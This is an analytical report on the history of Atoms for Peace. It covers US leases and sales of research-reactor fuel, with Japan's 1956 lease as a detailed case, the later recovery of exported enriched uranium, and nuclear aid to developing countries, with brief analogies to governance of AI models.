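Japan's nuclear industry became a source of restraint. After North Korea's first test in 2006, industry officials opposed even considering a Japanese bomb, because doing so might disrupt their plans to reprocess used fuel. However, the plants they wanted to protect also separate plutonium, which can be used in weapons. Japan had other strong reasons not to build weapons, including American protection and public opposition, so it is unclear how much difference the industry made.

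Fear of losing nuclear supplies also influenced Taiwan and South Korea when they gave up weapons programmes in the 1970s. But all four countries were allies or friends of the United States and had more than nuclear trade to lose. Miller treats them as easy cases for his argument. The threat had little effect on South Africa, whose leaders thought that sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they gave up the bomb. The United States never threatened France, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when other interests mattered more.

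The other source of pressure is attention from outside. Foreign companies visit power stations, inspectors check their fuel, and intelligence agencies know where to look. Miller tested this with sixty declassified American assessments of fifteen countries that were seeking weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of cases if the country had an energy programme and 52 per cent if it did not. Countries with energy programmes also faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which they sought weapons, compared with 9 per cent for those without.

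The analysts were not much more accurate about countries with energy programmes, because they overestimated progress there in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent for countries without such programmes. The government also chose which assessments to declassify and may have withheld some embarrassing failures. Still, the difference is large, and individual cases support it. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that Iraq could not have a bomb by the 1990s without a large foreign reactor. Iraq chose enrichment instead and kept most of it secret until the 1991 Gulf War.

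This is stronger evidence that energy programmes draw attention than that they reduce the desire for weapons. A government that expects to be caught may give up, keep its weapons work away from the reactors, or stop just short of a bomb. By one count, 21 countries have built enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. Miller thinks intelligence and sanctions are a large part of why they stopped there.

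He also suggests why cooperation agreements and IAEA aid might raise the risk when power stations do not. Losing a supply of reactor fuel can damage a whole economy, while losing a training course or technical advice does little harm. Modest help would then give a country skills without giving it much to lose. This explanation fits the evidence, but so does the simpler one that governments interested in weapons sought modest help.

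If Miller is right, an AI coalition would have more influence over a country whose banks and hospitals ran on the coalition's models than over one that had only sent engineers to its courses. Governments that build sovereign AI are trying to avoid this kind of dependence. India avoided it in its nuclear programme by buying from several suppliers and learning to make what it needed.

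## Could the supplier keep control by owning the fuel and taking it back?

During the first years of Atoms for Peace, the United States usually lent other countries the enriched uranium that fueled their research reactors. The borrower paid rent and had to return the uranium after using it. In theory, a country could have run a reactor this way for decades without owning any material it might later want for a weapon. The system didn't cover India's CIRUS reactor because it used no leased fuel.

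### The lease of November 1956

Japan and the AEC signed a typical lease on 23 November 1956, for a research reactor at Tokai-mura whose fuel was dissolved in water. Under "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement of Lease of Special Nuclear Material* (1956), the AEC leased Japan about 10 kilograms of uranium, enriched to between 19.5 and 20 per cent and containing 2 kilograms of U-235.

The sensitive work stayed in the United States. The AEC gave the uranium to an American contractor, which Japan paid to turn it into reactor fuel. An analyst chosen by both governments then tested samples in the United States to determine how enriched the fuel was. Although the United States still owned the fuel, Japan took on almost all of the risk. When Japan accepted the fuel at an American port, it became responsible for keeping it safe and for any loss, whatever the cause. It also agreed to cover any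 claims against the US government.

Japan had to return all the fuel by 30 September 1960 unless the two sides agreed otherwise. If their agreement for cooperation ended earlier, the lease ended too, and Japan had to return the fuel at once. Japan paid for the shipping and for having an American plant turn the used fuel back into a form the AEC could store. It agreed to forgo payment for the plutonium in the used fuel because the quantity would be small, but made clear that this set no precedent for later leases.

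One of the two charges Japan paid for the uranium was a yearly use charge of 4 per cent of its original value. In August 1955 Strauss had announced a price of $25 per gram of U-235, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. At that price the 2,000 grams would have been worth $50,000 and the charge would have been $2,000 a year. A week before the signing, however, Eisenhower approved the cut to about $16, which would have made the uranium worth about $32,000 and the charge about $1,280. The lower charge is more likely because the lease applied whatever price was in force when Japan received the fuel.

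The other charge was for uranium the reactor used up. Analysts in the United States would measure the returned fuel, and Japan would pay for the value it had lost. Reactors of this type generally ran at less than 100 kilowatts. Even running continuously at 100 kilowatts, one would use only about 45 grams of U-235 a year, worth roughly $700. At that rate, Japan's two charges together would have been about $2,000 a year.

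The amount of uranium was also small by military standards. Two kilograms of U-235 is 8 per cent of the 25 kilograms that the IAEA assumes one bomb requires, and Japan would have had to enrich it much further before using it in a bomb. If Japan had refused to return the fuel, the United States would have lost about $32,000, but Japan would still have been a long way from a weapon.

A lease is not very different from a sale if the supplier extends it whenever the borrower asks. Japan took out a second lease in May 1957, with the same return date of 30 September 1960. Five weeks before that date, a Japanese diplomat wrote to the AEC asking to keep the fuel until 1968, and the AEC agreed the same day. Japan was a friendly country that still needed the fuel, so the AEC had little reason to refuse.

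### The 20 per cent limit

The lease's limit on enrichment was a compromise between the needs of reactors and the danger of weapons. In 1954 the National Security Council decided that fuel for foreign research reactors should not be of "weapons quality", but the phrase had no official definition. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*, a draft staff paper from that year, proposed one.

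The staff estimated that uranium below about 5 per cent could not explode in any quantity. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, thought 10 per cent uranium unsuitable for any practical weapon. Above 10 per cent, the danger depended on how much a country had. The staff used a rough formula for the least uranium, in kilograms, that could produce an explosion equal to 1,000 tons of TNT:

uranium needed = 2 ÷ C^1.7

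Here C is the fraction of the uranium that is U-235. The formula gives 31 kilograms for uranium enriched to 20 per cent (C = 0.2) and only 2.4 kilograms at 90 per cent. These amounts are lower than the IAEA's because the formula describes a small weapon of the design that needed the least material. The staff proposed that no country should hold more 20 per cent uranium than the formula allowed, and they thought making a weapon even from the full 31 kilograms would take "the utmost ingenuity". Japan's 10 kilograms was about a third of the limit.

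A 10 per cent limit on enrichment would have been safer, but it would have made the reactors much worse. American research reactors commonly used uranium enriched to 93 per cent. The staff calculated that a reactor redesigned for 20 per cent fuel would need only 20 to 25 per cent more U-235 to work as well, while one using 10 per cent fuel might need two or three times as much.

Less enriched fuel contains more U-238 and so produces more plutonium, a disadvantage for a supplier worried about weapons. The staff estimated that a 30-megawatt reactor using 20 per cent fuel would produce about 0.6 grams of plutonium a day. At that rate, making enough for one bomb would take more than 36 years, and most of the reactors on offer were far smaller, so the staff were right to worry more about the uranium.

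The limit did not last long. By mid-1958 the AEC was prepared to supply highly enriched fuel for research reactors that held up to 8 kilograms of U-235 at a time, if the recipient accepted comprehensive safeguards. Denmark was negotiating to be the first customer, for fuel enriched to 90 per cent. By the AEC's formula, a full load of this fuel contained more than three times the uranium needed for a small weapon.

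The change had a technical reason. In the 1960s many countries built more powerful reactors or upgraded old ones, and these needed more U-235 in the same space. At 20 per cent enrichment, a fuel plate has to hold more than four times as much uranium as at 93 per cent to contain the same amount of U-235. Engineers could have developed denser fuel, but raising the enrichment was easier. Operators of many smaller reactors switched too, although their reactors would have run well on 20 per cent uranium, and some later said they had not considered anything else. American exports of highly enriched uranium peaked in 1967 at more than 2,500 kilograms.

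### From loan to sale

The United States gave up ownership of the fuel while the fuel was becoming more dangerous. The Department of Energy's *Record of Decision for the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (1996) dates the change to 1964. Earlier agreements provided for leasing the fuel and explicitly required its return after use, while most later ones provided for its sale. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Recovery of Highly Enriched Uranium Provided to Foreign Countries* (2004) notes that the sales did not require buyers to return anything.

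In practice, a good deal of fuel still came back. The United States began accepting used fuel from foreign research reactors in 1958, according to *History of the U.S. Origin Program and its Current End State* (2019) by Galan and Jackson, two Energy Department officials. It continued to do so after 1964 under what became known as the Off-Site Fuels Policy. The IAEA's *Return of Research Reactor Spent Fuel to the Country of Origin* (2008) counts more than 12,000 fuel elements shipped to the United States between 1963 and 1989.

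Voluntary return worked without a lease because both sides wanted it. Research reactors have little room to store used fuel, so operators were glad to be rid of it. The US government wanted the uranium left in the fuel, reportedly for its own weapons, and extracted it at Savannah River in South Carolina. But the arrangement depended on the United States continuing to want the fuel.

### When the United States stopped taking fuel back

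After India's test, the United States turned against highly enriched fuel. In 1978 it started a programme to convert research reactors at home and abroad to low-enriched fuel. Engineers would make the new fuel denser so that the reactors still performed well. Conversion was expensive, and a converted reactor could usually do less. Foreign operators agreed on the understanding that the United States would keep accepting their used fuel.

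The policy of accepting used fuel then expired, at the end of 1988 for highly enriched fuel and at the end of 1992 for low-enriched fuel. The Energy Department, which had taken over this work from the AEC, decided it could not renew the policy until it had studied the environmental effects. The public objected to a short study in 1991, and the department decided only in mid-1993 to carry out a full one. About 900 people attended 17 hearings on the draft, and some asked why the United States should accept used fuel from allies that could look after it themselves.

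*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes the consequences. In September 1993 the head of BR2, a Belgian research reactor, told the department that the reactor's storage pool was overloaded and that it would have to shut down unless 144 used fuel elements were removed by the end of the year. Its operators were negotiating to have them reprocessed at a plant at Dounreay in Scotland, but offered to reconsider if the United States guaranteed by 1 October that it would take them.

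The department did not reply, and BR2's operator signed the Scottish contract. On 26 October the energy secretary approved emergency measures to accept the fuel. The department offered BR2's operator up to $600,000 to get out of the contract and a price below the department's own costs, but the operator went ahead with Dounreay. The operator of a German reactor sent 132 fuel elements there that autumn because he no longer thought he could rely on the Americans.

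Reprocessing at Dounreay separated out highly enriched uranium that could go into new fuel, so weapons-usable material went back into circulation. The plant also accepted only highly enriched fuel, which gave operators who relied on it a reason not to convert to low-enriched fuel, or to switch back if they already had. The United States could not forbid the shipments, because its agreement with Euratom allowed members to reprocess American fuel within the community without US consent.

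The American position was also awkward because the United States still used highly enriched fuel at home. By 1994 only five of the 35 American university reactors that used it had converted, and the Energy Department's own four research reactors still ran on it. The department also asked eight universities to delay conversions they were ready to make, so that it could use the space at Savannah River for foreign fuel.

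### The programme of 1996

In May 1996 the Department of Energy began accepting used fuel again. It planned to take up to 19.2 tonnes of uranium, in about 22,700 fuel elements, from 41 countries. Reactors could send fuel they used over the next ten years and had three more years to ship it. The department wanted to recover as much American highly enriched uranium as possible and give operators time to convert and make their own plans for waste. It said it did not want to accept foreign fuel indefinitely.

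Japan had paid for everything under the 1956 lease, but now the United States paid most of the transport costs for poorer countries and charged them nothing to dispose of the fuel. Rich countries paid up to $4,500 per kilogram, a price the department kept low so that they would not choose reprocessing instead. The fees covered about 84 per cent of the department's spending up to 2004, excluding the eventual cost of permanent disposal.

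Recovery was slow at first. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004) found that the programme had recovered 914 of the about 5,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium within its scope. Eleven of the 34 countries that had received such uranium had returned all of it. Another eleven had no agreement to return everything they held. A university in Austria wanted to return its fuel but could not afford the transport.

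The government extended the programme in 2004 and closed it on 12 May 2019. By then, according to Galan and Jackson, 31 countries and Taiwan had sent back 10,606 fuel elements, a little under half the number planned in 1996. Some of the rest had been sent for reprocessing or stored at home, which the department accepted in countries such as Belgium and the Netherlands.

### What the auditors could find

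A supplier that owns the fuel also needs to know where it is. GAO's *Obstacles to U.S. Ability To Control and Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982) called the government's central computer record of these exports incomplete and inaccurate.

In 1992 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear exports, to report where the highly enriched uranium was. The NRC estimated that 17,500 kilograms remained abroad. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), the NRC verified the location of 1,160 kilograms, or less than 7 per cent. The shortfall was probably less serious than it sounds. Congress had allowed only 90 days, and in eight of 36 cases the holder did not answer in time. In 22 of the other 28, the NRC's estimate matched the holder's, but no agency went on to finish the comparison.

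The agreements for cooperation did not make it easy to keep track of the fuel. Most let the United States ask for an inventory, but none required regular reports, and by 2011 it was comparing records every year with only five partners. Japan's annual report ran to 69 pages, while Euratom's covered 27 countries in one page and did not show which country held what. The agreements also gave American officials no right to visit sites to check security. They made 55 visits by permission between 1994 and 2010, and found that security met international guidelines about half the time. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. Fails To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (2015) reported that American teams had not visited 11 sites with more than 3,500 kilograms of this uranium in over 20 years.

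Officials told GAO that they did not need to compare records with every partner each year, partly because IAEA inspectors already checked that nobody was diverting material. That is a fair answer if the only worry is a secret weapons programme, but not if a supplier wants to use its rights as the source of the fuel, because the inspectors do not record which country supplied the material and they keep their findings confidential. Australia, which exports uranium for power stations, compares records with all its partners every year and reports the results to its parliament.

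In 2014 the NRC published a much fuller account. Its staff had reviewed nearly 1,700 exports and 1,400 imports, according to *Disposition of Certain U.S. Exports of High Enriched Uranium* (2015), by NRC officials Horn and Emche. The table shows the NRC's figures for the highly enriched uranium that the United States had exported for research and test reactors since 1957, as quoted in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *US NRC releases report on the use of HEU in research reactors* (2014).

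| Position at the end of 2012 | Kilograms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to the United States | 7,700 | 34% |
| Still abroad, in 20 countries | 6,100 | 27% |
| Diluted to low-enriched uranium | 4,300 | 19% |
| Used up in reactors | 2,400 | 11% |
| Records that the NRC could not reconcile | 1,600 | 7% |
| Left in very dilute waste | 500 | 2% |
| **Total exported** | **22,600** | **100%** |

The 1,600 kilograms is probably a gap in the paperwork and not a theft, but a supplier cannot rule out theft when that much uranium is missing from its records. At the average enrichment of American exports, it would be enough for more than 40 bombs by the IAEA's figure.

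Horn and Emche report that about 80 per cent of the returns came before 1990, under the old policy and while the United States still wanted the uranium. Much of the rest was never likely to come back. In 2011 officials told GAO that 12,400 of the 17,500 kilograms were not eligible for return. Most of this was in fuel from German, French and Japanese reactors. The United States had no way to dispose of that fuel, and the officials considered it well protected. That left roughly 5,200 kilograms. Government Executive's *Energy Department restructures efforts to recover foreign uranium* (2004) reports that the Energy Department's inspector general expected about half of that amount to be recovered, which would be about 15 per cent of the total abroad.

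### When a supplier could use its position

A supplier can threaten to withhold new fuel as well as ask for old fuel back. In the 1970s, fear of losing their fuel supply was one of several pressures that ended weapons programmes in Taiwan and South Korea. Both were still fairly cooperative in 2004. Taiwan had signed a contract to return all its American highly enriched uranium by 2009. South Korea had shut down its reactor and returned the used fuel, but had not agreed to give up the unused fuel, which is easier to handle and therefore more useful for making a weapon.

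At Tarapur the United States tried to use fuel to make India accept full inspection, which the 1978 act demanded but the United States had not asked for when it helped India build the power station. India refused. Supplying fuel for another country's reactor also gives the supplier something to lose from a quarrel. This had restrained the United States earlier, when the AEC's staff wanted to settle Tarapur before criticising the 1974 test.

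The clearest failures to recover fuel were in Iran and Pakistan. The United States had supplied both with highly enriched fuel for a research reactor when they were friendly. By 2004 relations with Iran had been hostile for 25 years, and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons. American diplomats sounded out both governments about returning the fuel, without success. Both reactors had already converted to low-enriched fuel, so the Americans could not offer replacement fuel in exchange. A State Department official told GAO that recovering the fuel would take a political breakthrough like those in Serbia and Libya, which had recently given up Russian-supplied uranium.

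American law now requires nuclear cooperation agreements with countries that have no nuclear weapons to give the United States the right to demand material and equipment back if the country explodes a nuclear device or ends IAEA inspection. This right may help deter a breach, and it gives the supplier a legal claim afterwards, but a government that has already broken the agreement has little reason to return the fuel.

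Offering something in exchange worked better. Romania agreed to return its highly enriched fuel once it had received new low-enriched fuel. Jamaica's small reactor had enough fuel to last for many years, so in 2004 its operators had no plans to convert. In 2015 American officials helped them switch to low-enriched fuel and took the old core away. Israel's operators were interested in converting, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group prohibited exports of low-enriched fuel to Israel under a rule meant to put pressure on countries that did not accept full inspection. The rule gave Israel a reason to keep the more dangerous fuel.

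Owning the fuel therefore gave the United States real control only under fairly demanding conditions. The recipient had to need new fuel, or a place to send the old, and have no better option elsewhere. The United States had to know where the fuel was and be ready to take it back. The two governments also had to be on good terms when the fuel was due, which nobody could promise when signing a lease. The small quantity and low enrichment of the fuel probably did more to make the 1956 lease safe than the ownership clause did, because they limited the damage if everything else failed. Ownership also relied on the fact that a borrower who returns fuel no longer has it, whereas a borrower who returns AI model weights can keep a copy.

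### The fuel pool and take-back today

Eisenhower's original plan would have made an international agency the lender. Recipients might have found it harder to accuse such an agency of serving American interests, and it might have kept accepting returned fuel when politics stopped the United States from doing so. But the agency that was created, the IAEA, never received a large stock of fuel and mostly arranged individual transfers between a supplier and a recipient. Pakistan got its research reactor fuel through one of these transfers, and the IAEA's involvement gave the United States inspection but did not bring the fuel back.

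The IAEA later helped collect fuel. In 1996 its director general wrote to the American energy secretary, and the IAEA credits that letter with helping to revive American take-back. The agency also ran training courses on preparing shipments, and it did more for fuel of Soviet origin. Moscow had also taken fuel back from its customers, but stopped in 1991. From 1999 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked together to restart those shipments, largely at American expense. By 2008 they had returned 446 kilograms of unused highly enriched uranium to Russia from nine countries, and the IAEA had spent €4 million on ten heavy casks for carrying used fuel.

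The United States still takes some fuel back, case by case. Under a policy that runs until May 2029, it can make exceptions to the 2019 closing date, for example when a reactor shuts down or converts, or when a shipment would remove a significant amount of weapons-usable material. Storage remains difficult. In 2019 the Idaho laboratory that takes one common type of research reactor fuel could not accept any more, and officials did not expect that to change soon.

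The most recent removal was from Venezuela. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the programme within the Energy Department, announced on 8 May that it had taken away the country's last 13.5 kilograms of enriched uranium (NNSA, 2026). The reactor had stopped operating in 1991. The United States had collected its own fuel in 1998 and 1999, but this batch had come from Britain (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *HEU removed from Venezuela*, 2026) and stayed for another 27 years. Once the American and Venezuelan governments wanted it gone, the team removed it less than six weeks after first visiting the site. NNSA says it has removed or confirmed the disposal of more than 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium since 1996, only about 200 kilograms more than its total in September 2019.

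The day before, NNSA's *U.S. Secures Largest-Ever HALEU Shipment to Power American Nuclear Industry* (2026) had announced a much larger shipment, 1.7 tonnes of uranium from a closed Japanese research facility. HALEU is uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent, as was the fuel the AEC lent Japan in 1956. Several new American reactor designs need it, and supplies are short. NNSA also plans to turn the Venezuelan uranium into HALEU. The United States again has a use for the fuel it takes back, as it did before 1988.

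## Did developing countries receive what they were promised?

In December 1953 Eisenhower told the General Assembly that experts would apply atomic energy to "the needs of agriculture, medicine and other peaceful activities" and bring "abundant electrical energy" to countries short of power. He added that "peaceful power from atomic energy is no dream of the future", because scientists had already proved it possible. They had done so in a limited sense in December 1951, when an experimental reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs. But no reactor supplied a public grid until a small Soviet one did in June 1954, and nobody yet knew what such electricity would cost.

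Eisenhower did not say how much countries would receive, when, or who would pay. He thought that scientists would soon make atomic power economical everywhere if they had enough fissionable material. A shortage of material turned out not to be the obstacle, since by mid-1959 other countries had received less than 2 per cent of the U-235 he had set aside for them.

### Research reactors and courses

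The offer of research reactors was much more specific. The United States would pay half the cost of a buyer's reactor, up to $350,000.

Richer countries were the first to use the offer. By February 1957 the United States had negotiated research reactor agreements with 33 countries, 19 of them developing countries in Latin America, Asia and the Middle East. But the State Department and AEC listed 16 research reactors that American companies had sold abroad, and 14 were for Europe and Japan, while the other two were for Brazil and Venezuela.

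The United States had offered small reactors, and many developing countries got one. By the end of 1965, American-designed research reactors had started up in Brazil, the Congo, Venezuela, Taiwan, Turkey, Thailand, South Korea, South Vietnam, the Philippines, Indonesia, Colombia and Pakistan. Some later stood idle for long periods because their owners lacked money, staff or a clear use for them.

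The United States also delivered the training it had promised. More than a thousand foreigners had taken AEC courses by 1959, and some of the teaching was designed for poorer countries. A programme at the University of Puerto Rico would teach Latin American students in Spanish. The AEC was also helping an agricultural institute in Turrialba, Costa Rica, set up a radioisotope laboratory, training its staff and supplying a radioactive cobalt source for irradiating plants in the field.

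### Power stations

No developing country had a nuclear power station by the end of 1965. Ten years later three did, India with three reactors and Pakistan and Argentina with one each. Together the five reactors could generate about 1,000 megawatts, roughly as much as one large American reactor of the time.

The table gives the year each place first received nuclear electricity. It leaves out Europe and the former Soviet Union but includes some places that have since become rich.

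| Where | First nuclear electricity | Supplier of the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1969 | United States |
| Pakistan | 1971 | Canada |
| Argentina | 1974 | West Germany |
| South Korea | 1977 | United States |
| Taiwan | 1977 | United States |
| Brazil | 1982 | United States |
| South Africa | 1984 | France |
| Mexico | 1989 | United States |
| China | 1991 | Own design |
| Iran | 2011 | Russia |
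| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | South Korea |
| Bangladesh | 2026 | Russia |

The United States supplied five of these twelve first reactors, the last of them to Mexico. China now has more than 50 reactors and India more than 20, so these two countries, which build their own reactors, produce most of the developing world's nuclear electricity. South Africa has the only nuclear power station in Africa. It supplies about 5 per cent of the country's electricity, according to Abayomi (2026) in *World Bank Funding Shift Opens Door for Africa's Small Nuclear Plants*.

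The delay was already visible in 1957. The United States had negotiated agreements on power reactors with eight countries, all of them rich: Britain, Canada, Belgium, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Australia, France and Norway. It was still discussing agreements with 16 others, including India, Pakistan, the Philippines and Tunisia. The State Department and AEC recorded that the government had budgeted no grant money for foreign power reactors. Nobody had asked the Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods, for a loan to build one.

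### Why nuclear power did not suit poor countries

A power station can shut down without warning, and the rest of the grid then has to make up the loss, so engineers commonly try to keep any one unit below about a tenth of the grid's total capacity. A 150-megawatt reactor would therefore need a grid of about 1,500 megawatts, and few developing countries had a grid that large in the 1950s.

The AEC tried to solve this with smaller reactors. In 1955 it invited designs for plants suitable for export, received seven proposals and accepted four. It expected to have plants of 10 to 25 megawatts by 1962. American companies operating abroad also planned three reactors in Latin America and one in the Philippines, and had awarded contracts for the three in Latin America. None of these company reactors went into operation. Of the four export designs, only two became working plants, at Elk River in Minnesota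 and Piqua in Ohio, and both had closed by 1968.

Small reactors have a basic economic problem. A reactor a sixth of the size still needs shielding, a control room and trained operators, so it costs much more than a sixth as much. Engineers often estimate the cost of a plant like this:

total cost ∝ (size)^0.6

By this rule, a 25-megawatt reactor costs about twice as much per kilowatt as a 150-megawatt one.

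Italy's first nuclear plant, at Garigliano, shows what that could mean for a poor country. The World Bank lent $40 million for it in 1959, according to World Nuclear News' *World Bank and IAEA backing new nuclear for development*, and NucNet, a nuclear news agency, reports that the loan covered almost two-thirds of the construction cost. The total was therefore a little over $60 million, or about $400 per kilowatt for a plant of 150 megawatts. The following rough comparison assumes that each plant runs for 7,000 hours a year:

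- **Large reactor in Italy.** At 5 per cent interest, $400 per kilowatt costs $20 a year, or about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- **Small reactor in a poor country.** At twice the cost per kilowatt and 10 per cent interest, the charge is $80 a year, or about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour.
- **Oil-fired plant in the same country.** If it costs $200 per kilowatt, interest at 10 per cent comes to about 0.3 cents. A barrel of oil cost roughly $2 and could generate about 500 kilowatt-hours, which adds 0.4 cents for fuel. The total is 0.7 cents.

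Even without the cost of uranium and staff, electricity from a small reactor was more expensive than electricity from oil. Remote regions might have been an exception, as Eisenhower suggested when he spoke of the Andes, because carrying oil inland raised its price. But most poor countries could get far more electricity for their money from oil, coal or rivers. They also had very few people who could run a reactor.

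Low-interest loans could change the result. In 1963 the United States lent India $80 million for Tarapur over 40 years at 0.75 per cent. At that rate, the interest on a capital cost of $400 per kilowatt falls to about 0.04 cents per kilowatt-hour. Canada also lent Pakistan much of the money for Karachi. Lending on these terms was a political choice, and suppliers offered them to very few countries.

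After 1973 oil became several times more expensive, which made nuclear power much more attractive. Brazil, Mexico, Iran and the Philippines ordered reactors in the 1970s. But by then suppliers were tightening their export rules because of India's nuclear test, and in the early 1980s high interest rates and debt left many developing countries unable to borrow. The Philippines fared worst. An American company built a 620-megawatt plant at Bataan for more than $2 billion. It was ready in the mid-1980s but never generated any electricity, and the country was repaying the debt until 2007.

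### Medicine, crops and insects

The promises about medicine and farming did better, partly because the equipment was cheaper and did not need a large grid.

In a 1986 television interview (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), Usmani, the former head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission, said his country had gained a great deal from its American research reactor. The reactor produced isotopes for hospitals, farms and factories. The commission now runs about twenty cancer hospitals.

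Plant breeders irradiate seeds to cause random mutations, grow the plants and keep the few that are better than their parents. A laboratory of Pakistan's atomic energy commission used this method to produce a cotton variety, NIAB-78, which it released in 1983. The variety ripened early and became the most widely grown in the country. Pakistan's cotton crop more than doubled between 1982 and 1991, but farmers also used more fertiliser and pesticide in those years, so the variety accounts for only part of the increase.

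Insect control gives the clearest results. Workers breed large numbers of a pest, sterilise them with radiation and release them. Wild females that mate with sterile males have no offspring, so the population shrinks. The screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living animals, reached Libya in the late 1980s. A campaign backed by the IAEA and the UN's food agency released more than a billion sterile flies from Mexico. The number of infested animals recorded in Libya fell from over 12,000 in 1990 to six in 1991. A similar project removed the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly cattle disease, from the main island of Zanzibar by 1997.

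These successes take continued work to maintain. Similar methods had eliminated the screwworm from Central America, but since 2023 the fly has spread back through the region and into Mexico.

Access to cancer treatment has improved, but a large gap remains. Africa had 63 radiotherapy machines in 1991 and 277 in 2010, but 29 of its 52 countries still had none. The G-77 (2026), the main group of developing countries at the UN, praises the IAEA's current cancer programme, Rays of Hope, and reports that it has 18 regional centres for training and support, 11 of them in G-77 countries. The group also points out that some developing countries still have no radiotherapy.

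### Who pays for the IAEA's help

The IAEA delivers most of this help through its technical cooperation programme, which provides equipment, experts and training. Members have to pay into the agency's regular budget, which covers inspection among other things, but contributions to the technical cooperation fund are voluntary. Each year the members agree on a target for the fund and how much each should give.

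Members paid €91.2 million of the €96 million target for 2024, or 95 per cent, according to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025). Of 177 members, 111 paid their full share or more, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. The United States paid €23.7 million and China €13.9 million. The Democratic Republic of the Congo paid €50,000, though its share was €9,600. Most of the members that paid nothing were small or poor, but Spain also paid nothing, and its share of nearly €2 million made up about two-fifths of the shortfall.

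Donors also gave €34 million outside the fund, often for projects they had chosen. Together with some smaller items, this brought the programme's total for the year to €135 million, 72 per cent more than in 2015. But the programme serves roughly 150 countries, so that is an average of less than €1 million each. The whole sum would pay for about 1 per cent of the new power station in Bangladesh. The programme can equip a laboratory or train a team of doctors, but it could never have provided electricity for power-starved areas.

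By comparison, members' compulsory payments to the IAEA came to €423 million in 2024. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) complains that the agency spends most of its regular budget on safeguards and leaves technical cooperation dependent on donations. This is exaggerated, since safeguards take about two-fifths of the regular budget. Iran also paid none of its €342,720 share of the voluntary fund in 2024, though sanctions make it hard to transfer money abroad. But the ministry's main point is correct. The suppliers made funding compulsory for safeguards, which were their priority, and left it voluntary for technical cooperation, which the recipients cared about more.

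Payment improved in 2025, when members paid 99.6 per cent of the target, which had risen to €98 million, as set out in the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024). The G-77 welcomed this but noted that the programme's total new resources had fallen because donors gave less outside the fund. The group objects to relying on such donations, which governments can stop at any time, and says that the money is still not "sufficient, assured and predictable".

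### The complaint about Article IV

Money is only part of a longer dispute. At NPT review conferences, held about every five years since 1975, developing members have argued that suppliers do not honour Article IV, the treaty's promise of cooperation on peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

Developing countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty first complained that countries outside it did just as well. India, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had refused to sign, yet they were among the main buyers of nuclear technology in the developing world. After 1975 the complaints shifted to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members had agreed on export rules without consulting their customers. In 1978 the United States applied new conditions to existing agreements. An IAEA committee began trying to write rules to assure countries of supplies in 1980, but gave up in 1987 without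 agreement. A UN conference on peaceful nuclear cooperation that year also failed to agree on principles. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group revived the original complaint by exempting India from its rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspection.

In its June 2026 statements, the G-77 raised the more practical grievances that some governments delay or refuse exports of equipment for IAEA projects, or deny visas to experts and trainees from developing countries. The group also opposes making technical cooperation depend on a country's security arrangements or any other condition.

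Suppliers reply that Article IV protects only peaceful uses and does not entitle a country to any particular plant. They have good reason to be careful with enrichment and reprocessing, and research has linked even some IAEA assistance to proliferation. That risk is a much better reason to refuse a reprocessing plant than to delay hospital equipment. Developing countries' complaint is strongest where a member has accepted inspection of all its nuclear material and still cannot get ordinary equipment, or where a supplier changes the terms after the sale. It is weaker on electricity, because Article IV never obliged anyone to pay for power stations.

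### The World Bank and the newest plants

The World Bank did not finance another new nuclear plant after Garigliano, and it formally banned such lending in 2013. Germany and some other large contributors opposed nuclear lending because they feared accidents in countries with little experience.

The World Bank's board lifted its ban on financing nuclear energy on 10 June 2025. The bank will now consider funding new projects and life extensions for existing reactors, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *World Bank to fund SMRs and nuclear life extensions* (2025). Ajay Banga, its president, expects electricity demand in developing countries to more than double by 2035. eNCA's *World Bank lifts ban on nuclear energy financing* reports his estimate that annual investment in generation, grids and storage must rise from $280 billion to about $630 billion. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary,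 Scott Bessent, told Congress that Banga had made nuclear energy a priority, according to IANS's *Ajay Banga makes nuclear energy World Bank priority* (2026).

Two months later, on 17 November, Bangladesh's first reactor began supplying electricity. Pakistani officials had first proposed a nuclear plant at the site, Rooppur, in the early 1960s, when Bangladesh was East Pakistan. Xinhua's *Bangladeshi first nuclear power unit joins national grid* (2026) reports that the reactor supplied 350 megawatts at first and will run on trial for ten months before it reaches its full capacity of 1,200 megawatts. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, expects a second unit of the same size to start up in 2027. Russia built the plant and lent about 90 per cent of its roughly $12.65 billion cost. It is also building four reactors in Egypt, the first of which is due in 2028. The countries now getting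 the nuclear power Eisenhower described are mostly getting it from Russia, the successor to his main rival, and are borrowing heavily to pay for it.

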